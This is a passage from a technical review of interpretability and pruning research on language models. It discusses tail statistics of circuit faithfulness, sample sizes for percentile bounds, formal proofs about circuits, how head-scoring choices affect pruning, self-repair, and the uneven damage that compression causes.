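|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 6.66 | 3.77 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | 5.57 | 5.64 | 3.09 |

The worst pair for name completion included an ordinary sentence in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The full model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involve romantic objects, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. If so, those parts would have a rare trigger, like the attention heads this report covers.

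The top ten pairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six repeat the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different replacements. The top ten contain only six distinct sentences, and three of those involve a basketball. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also broke the results down by object and found that "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly, but they used the same million pairs that had suggested the pattern. A second experiment, in which the replacement prompt had the same object and place as the original, gives better support. Its ten worst pairs have ten different sentences, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. With eight possible objects, one would expect two or three by chance.

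For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement prompt, which pushes the circuit toward the parameter name "file". The failure may be due more to that prompt than to the ten functions. The greater-than circuit did best, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Those cases combine a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement ending in 01, which leaves nearly all of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think this mismatch plausibly explains the high values. It can't be the whole explanation, because if the two predictions were uniform over the 5 and the 98 valid answers, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or 2.98, well below 5.31.

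In the main experiment, the tails are at most slightly thicker than a normal distribution's. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The maximum is 5.57 and 5.64 standard deviations above the mean for two tasks, and less than 4.9 for the greater-than task. In the second experiment, which used matched replacements, the tail for name completion is much thicker. The mean fell to 0.59 but the maximum only to 8.83, which is 15.47 standard deviations above the mean. The percentiles between them are close to those of an exponential distribution, which is still much more even than the effect of head A. Mixing all prompts with all replacements seems to have raised the divergence nearly everywhere and made the rare failures stand out less.

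The researchers removed everything outside the circuit at once, so none of these figures measures the effect of a single head. A large divergence could come from one missing head or from dozens of components. Restoring the missing heads one at a time on the worst prompts could narrow down the cause. The prompts also follow fixed templates, and they measured the divergence only at the end of each prompt, so the results don't show how effects are spread over the tokens of ordinary text.

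### How many samples a percentile needs

A percentile from a sample can be too low, just as a mean can. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a simple result about this that holds for any distribution, including the per-token effects of a head. To get an upper limit on the true $p$-quantile, choose a small margin $\epsilon$ and take the sample's $(p+\epsilon)$-quantile. For $n$ independent samples, the probability that this value is at least as large as the true quantile is

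$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the chance of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The reason is that the limit is too low only if at least $(p+\epsilon)n$ of the samples fall below the true quantile, when about $pn$ of them should.

| Quantile | Margin | Confidence | Samples needed |
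|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 99% | 2,437 |
| 99th percentile | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

The 96th percentile of 1,282 independent samples is an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The million pairs in the main experiment aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, in which case the 96th percentile is an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with 92% confidence.

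Tokens from the same document aren't independent either, so running a head over 1,282 consecutive tokens isn't enough. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the loss on one random token from each of 10,000 texts. If the texts are independent, 10,000 tokens are plenty for the 99th percentile but too few for the last row of the table. The maximum has no comparable guarantee. With 1,000 independent samples, there is a 37% chance that the largest value falls below the true 99.9th percentile.

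### Guarantees by proof

A sample can't rule out a trigger it doesn't contain. A mathematical proof can in principle, but proofs have so far been practical only for very small models or very restricted sets of inputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models with a single attention head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so trying them all proves a model's accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible inputs of just four tokens.

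To shorten the proof, the researchers used their understanding of the head and applied what they call pessimal ablation to the parts of the model that understanding didn't cover. They assumed those parts took whatever values would hurt performance most, instead of replacing them with zeros or averages.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | about 140 trillion | at least 99.92% |
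| Separate checks of each part of the model | about 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | about 2 million | at least 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, in large part because of small unexplained terms. For instance, the head's attention depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and zeroing that part left the accuracy at 99.9%. An ordinary ablation would therefore show that order doesn't matter. But a proof has to allow for the worst way such terms could combine, and the allowance grows quickly as they accumulate. Larger models have many more of these terms.

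The guarantee is also about accuracy averaged over inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a worst-case bound, but the worst case is over the unexplained parts of the model. A model proven to be right at least 95.3% of the time could still always be wrong on some kind of input.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to a true worst case. For a circuit $C$ of a model $G$, they require

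$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in a region around the chosen inputs},$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full model. They join the two into one network with a shared input and use verification software to check that the outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. A second version of the guarantee fixes the inputs and covers every value that the removed components could take on inputs from such a region. This addresses the arbitrary choice between zero, mean and resample ablation, since the circuit has to match the model whichever of those values one puts in.

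Their experiments use image models, where a small region around a picture contains slightly altered versions of it. But a small region around one sentence's vectors would usually contain no other sentence, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a trigger in a different text.

They also give a toy example that shows a limitation of every score based on removing one head at a time. Suppose two components each add the same input bit to a sum, and only whether the sum is odd or even affects the answer. Their contributions cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing just one changes the answer on half of the inputs. Each component would therefore be rated essential by a maximum, a tail mean or a worst-case proof, although the model doesn't need the pair.

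## What the choice of score does to pruning

To prune a model, a researcher scores its heads or weights on a calibration set and removes the ones with the lowest scores. Ranking by the mean would not favor head A over head B, but ranking by a tail mean would protect head A. No study seems to have pruned the same model both ways and compared the damage. But researchers have tried replacing the mean with a median, and they have found that changing which tokens the score covers matters a great deal.

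### Treating loss spikes as noise

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, present a method called Causal Attribution Pruning. Their calibration set has 384 to 768 problems, drawn equally from GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). They split the problems into $K$ subsets, where $K$ is 3 or 5, zero one head at a time, and measure the average rise in loss on each subset. The head's score is essentially the median of these averages:

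$$\hat\Delta(h) = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_1(h), \dots, \Delta_K(h)\}.$$

They use the median because removing a head occasionally causes a very large rise in loss on a few problems, and they don't want those problems to determine the ranking.

The main experiments use $K = 3$ subsets of 128 problems each. If a head matters for only one of the 384 problems, two of the three averages are zero, so the median is zero however large the effect is. If a head's trigger occurs in one problem in 128 on average, there is about a 30% chance that at most one subset contains it, in which case the head scores zero.

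Head A would fare better. If each problem has 100 scored tokens and the triggers are spread evenly, each subset contains about 64 triggered tokens, and the median is close to the mean. The median therefore discards effects concentrated in a few problems but keeps effects on rare tokens that are spread over many problems. Since names and technical terms cluster in documents, many real triggers probably fall between these two cases.

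Sheth and colleagues treat large, rare effects as noise, while McDougall and colleagues studied them to find out what L10H7 does. Either approach can be right, depending on what causes the effects. An effect caused by a faulty problem or by zero ablation itself is poor evidence of what the head normally does. But if the effects share a trigger, recur on new problems with that trigger, and persist under mean or resample ablation, they are probably part of the head's function.

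For pruning, it also matters whether the researcher plans to remove a whole head or only part of it. Deleting a whole head does the same damage as zeroing it, so a spike caused by zeroing is damage that pruning would also do, even if the spike isn't evidence of the head's function. Causal Attribution Pruning removes only some of a head's weights, so zeroing the whole head may overstate the damage.

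Another argument for the median is that a few hundred problems are too few to reliably estimate an effect that occurs in one or two of them, and a single spike could move a head to the top of the ranking. The median avoids this by giving such heads a low score, but if the effect is real, collecting more problems that contain the trigger would be better.

Sheth and colleagues report that using the mean made rankings less stable and sometimes led to large drops on ARC-Challenge, but they give no figures for this. Stability alone wouldn't show that a score is better, because a score that ignores rare effects would be more stable even if those effects were real.

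### From head scores to pruned weights

Although the method scores heads, it prunes single weights. It first rescales the head scores to run from 1 to 10, then multiplies each weight's size by the factor for its head:

$$I(h) = 1 + 9\,\frac{\hat\Delta(h) - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}, \qquad S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\; I(h).$$

Pruning sets the weights with the lowest $S_{ij}$ across the whole model to zero. Weights in feed-forward layers, which don't belong to any head, get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

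A single extreme head, such as the one in Gemma-7B, can distort this rescaling. If the lowest score in that model were zero, the head with the next-largest effect (1.68 nats, compared with 79.78 for the extreme head) would get a factor of only 1.19, hardly more protection than a useless head. Using the median doesn't prevent this, because removing the extreme head does enormous damage on most text.

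Sheth and colleagues compared their method with Wanda, a standard pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Weights removed | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| 10% | Causal Attribution Pruning | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% |
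| 20% | Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% |
| 20% | Causal Attribution Pruning | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% |
| 50% | Causal Attribution Pruning | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% |

With 20% of the weights removed, Causal Attribution Pruning is 27 points ahead on ARC-Challenge and 7 points behind on GSM8K. Some of these differences probably have little to do with reasoning. Wanda did better on GSM8K after removing 20% of the weights than after removing 10%, which is hard to explain except by instability in the test. Guessing would give about 25% on ARC-Challenge and 50% on StrategyQA, so scores of 8.5% and 6.9% mean the models often failed to give an answer in the required format. The grader reads only the final line, so format errors could account for part of the 27-point gap.

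On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on every test at 10% and 20% pruning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the median, because Wanda doesn't score heads.

### Which tokens the score covers

Before choosing between a mean, a median and a tail mean, a researcher has to decide which tokens to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this choice on four models that reason step by step before answering. Two are versions of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Mishra mean-ablated each head and scored it by the rise in loss on one of three sets of tokens:

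- the final answer, with the model's reasoning in view
- the reasoning itself
- the final answer, with the reasoning removed from the text

Mishra then pruned whole query heads by removing their query and output weights, but kept the key and value weights because several heads share them in these models.

A drawback of scoring the final answer is that it has almost no loss when the reasoning is in the context. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model only has to repeat "42". In the distilled 7B model, the average loss on answer tokens was 0.00009 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.99991. Removing the reasoning raised the loss on the same tokens by 1.46 nats.

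When the answer's probability is this high, only a very large drop in its logit raises the loss much, so one head can end up with nearly all of the total score. Suppose one head adds 10 to the answer's logit and 100 others add 2 each. If the answer's probability is 0.99991, removing the strongest head raises the loss by 1.09 nats, while removing any one of the others raises it by 0.0006. The strongest head therefore has 95% of the total score, compared with 6% if the probability is 0.5.

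| Model | Loss on answer tokens | Top head's share of the score | Accuracy gained by scoring reasoning tokens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 96.9% | 27.6 points (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 26.0% | 32.2 points (26.4 to 38.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 99.6% | −1.1 points (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 59.8% | 20.5 points (−7.4 to 38.4) |

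The last column compares accuracy on GSM8K after pruning the same number of heads by each score, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Mishra pruned between 12% and 15% of the heads, the number at which pruning by reasoning tokens roughly halved the model's accuracy. Pruning that many heads by answer tokens left both 1.5B models with an accuracy of only about 4% or 5%. For both, pruning by reasoning tokens left higher accuracy with all five calibration samples.

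The 7B results are inconclusive. Mishra used only three calibration samples there, and the differences for the distilled model were −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, which are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a large drop.

### Why answer tokens gave bad rankings

Pruning by answer tokens probably did so badly because predicting a final answer, with or without the reasoning in view, doesn't use many of the heads that the model needs to write the reasoning. The nearly zero loss on answer tokens can't be the whole reason, because they have substantial loss when the reasoning is not in view, and pruning by them was just as harmful then. Accuracy was 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than with pruning by reasoning tokens in the two 1.5B models. A tail mean over answer tokens would have the same problem, since the heads needed for reasoning would have little effect on any of those tokens.

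Mishra predicted that the damage would be greatest where one head dominated the score, because the other heads would then be ranked almost at random. The results don't support this. The model with the most concentrated score showed no clear damage, and the one with the least concentrated score showed the most. But the results cover only four models, two of them poorly measured, so they don't establish the opposite either. In the distilled models, the dominant head also ranked first by reasoning tokens, so pruning by either score would keep it. The difference in accuracy must come from how the two scores rank the other heads.

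Mishra also tried to isolate heads that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on other text. The resulting ranking differed from the original no more than two versions of it, computed on separate halves of the calibration set, differed from each other. The difference between two slice means may therefore be too noisy to guide pruning, even when each mean is useful.

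### When loss and accuracy disagree

Mishra recommends judging pruned reasoning models by accuracy rather than perplexity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pruning by answer tokens gave a loss on reasoning tokens 0.35 nats lower than pruning by reasoning tokens did. But its accuracy was 20.5 points lower, although the interval for that difference includes zero.

The other models support the recommendation less strongly. In the distilled 7B model, pruning by answer tokens gave slightly lower loss and slightly higher accuracy, so the two measures agree. In the distilled 1.5B model, pruning by answer tokens raised the loss by 3.18 nats more than pruning by reasoning tokens did. That corresponds to a 24-fold higher perplexity, so the damage would have been easy to see in perplexity.

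Still, a mean loss could miss errors in reasoning. If pruning raises the loss by 4 nats on one digit in a 200-token solution, the mean rises by only 0.02 nats, but getting that digit wrong can make the final answer wrong.

### Calibration tokens when pruning single weights

Methods that prune single weights face the same choice. Many of them try to keep each layer's output close to the original on the calibration tokens, by minimizing

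$$\sum_t \lVert (W - \widehat W)\,x_t \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\widehat W$ is the pruned version of the weights $W$. This is a sum over tokens, so common kinds of token have the most influence.

In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) removed half of the weights from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, using a million calibration tokens of three kinds. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems.

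| Calibration tokens | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Problems and the model's own reasoning | 66.4% | 90.0% |
| Problems only | 49.6% | 81.2% |
| Web text | 35.6% | 74.4% |

On new problems, the 7B model calibrated on problems alone stayed slightly closer to the original while reading the problem, but the one calibrated on reasoning stayed closer while writing the solution. The model calibrated on reasoning finished the test in 35 minutes, while the one calibrated on web text took 135, because poorly pruned models tend to write longer solutions.

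*Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) found a similar advantage for reasoning text when trimming the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-14B.

### Pruning can also remove the backup

When a head is scored by removing it alone, the score reflects any self-repair by the rest of the model. Pruning removes many heads at once, possibly including those that did the repairing. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could matter on the name-completion task. They removed heads that copy the right name and recorded how far the right name's logit lead over the wrong name fell.

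In Pythia-2.8B, the removed heads had contributed 0.89 to the lead, but removing them lowered it by only 0.48. When the researchers held the main backup heads at their original outputs, so they couldn't respond to the removal, the lead fell by 1.32.

The amount of repair also depends on model size. Removing heads that together contributed about 0.8 slightly raised the lead in Pythia-410M but lowered it by 0.58 in Pythia-12B. Much of the repair in the small model came from copy-suppression heads like L10H7, and the largest model had much less suppression to release. A pruning rule that seems safe on a small model may therefore do more harm on a large one. Gupta and colleagues report averages over templated prompts, which don't show whether repair fails on every prompt or only on some.

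### Unusual examples after pruning single weights

The best-known evidence that average accuracy hides damage from pruning comes from image models. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 30 models trained at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 30% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but accuracy on 68 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.60%, and accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly.

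The 637 classes are strong evidence of uneven damage, but the 68 are not. Hooker and colleagues tested each of the 1,000 classes at the 5% level, so about 50 would come out significant by chance even if pruning affected them all equally.

They also identified the images for which the pruned models' most common prediction differed from the unpruned models'. With 90% of the weights removed, these were about a tenth of the test images. Even the unpruned models classified only about 40% of them correctly. People who looked at a sample judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage is therefore disagreement about images with no clear right answer.

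Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text with BERT and an older type of network. The texts on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed tended to be longer and harder to read, and occurred in both common and rare classes. Accuracy fell much more on these texts than on the whole test set, but that is partly true by definition, because pruning can't change accuracy on texts where the two models give the same answer.

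When newer language models are compressed, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the effects on accuracy often cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes "flips" and reports many of them even when a compressed model's accuracy barely moved. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models, mostly models with weights stored at lower precision. The typical share of answers that flipped was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those.

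It is less clear that rare knowledge suffers most. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters after pruning weights, dropping layers or lowering precision. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure things, even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong. In one mild setting, which dropped 5% of the layers, the models lost 19% of their correct answers about obscure things and 38% to 40% of the rest. The questions about obscure things that the models had answered correctly may have been unusually easy, such as those with answers that can be guessed from a name. On a second set of questions, the pattern was less consistent.

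How much pruning hurts a model can depend more on the kind of task than on how rare the facts are. In *UniComp* (2026), LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

### Memorized text after removing whole heads

Unlike these studies of unusual examples, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They found a much larger gap between average performance and performance on one kind of text. They trained an on-off gate for each head of GPT-2 XL while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective rewarded closing gates and penalized any increase in the average loss on Wikipedia text. Training closed 729 of the model's 1,200 heads, and perplexity on separate Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

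Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro then tested the pruned model on 5,540 passages that the original model could recite from its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of each passage, the pruned model reproduced the next 32 exactly for only 473 of them. They consider this a benefit, since reciting training data can violate privacy or copyright. But it also means heads that look redundant on average can still be necessary for a particular behavior.

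However, exact recitation is a strict test. If each token had an independent 7.4% chance of being wrong, the model would recite 8.5% of the passages exactly, the same share as in the experiment. The pruned model might therefore still predict most of the memorized tokens correctly.

The damage seems greater on memorized text than on other text. The average gap between the model's top two logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't report the loss on ordinary web text, so it isn't clear how much of the damage is specific to recitation and how much comes from choosing heads by their effect on Wikipedia alone. Measuring the loss on each token of both kinds of text, before and after pruning, would help separate these effects.
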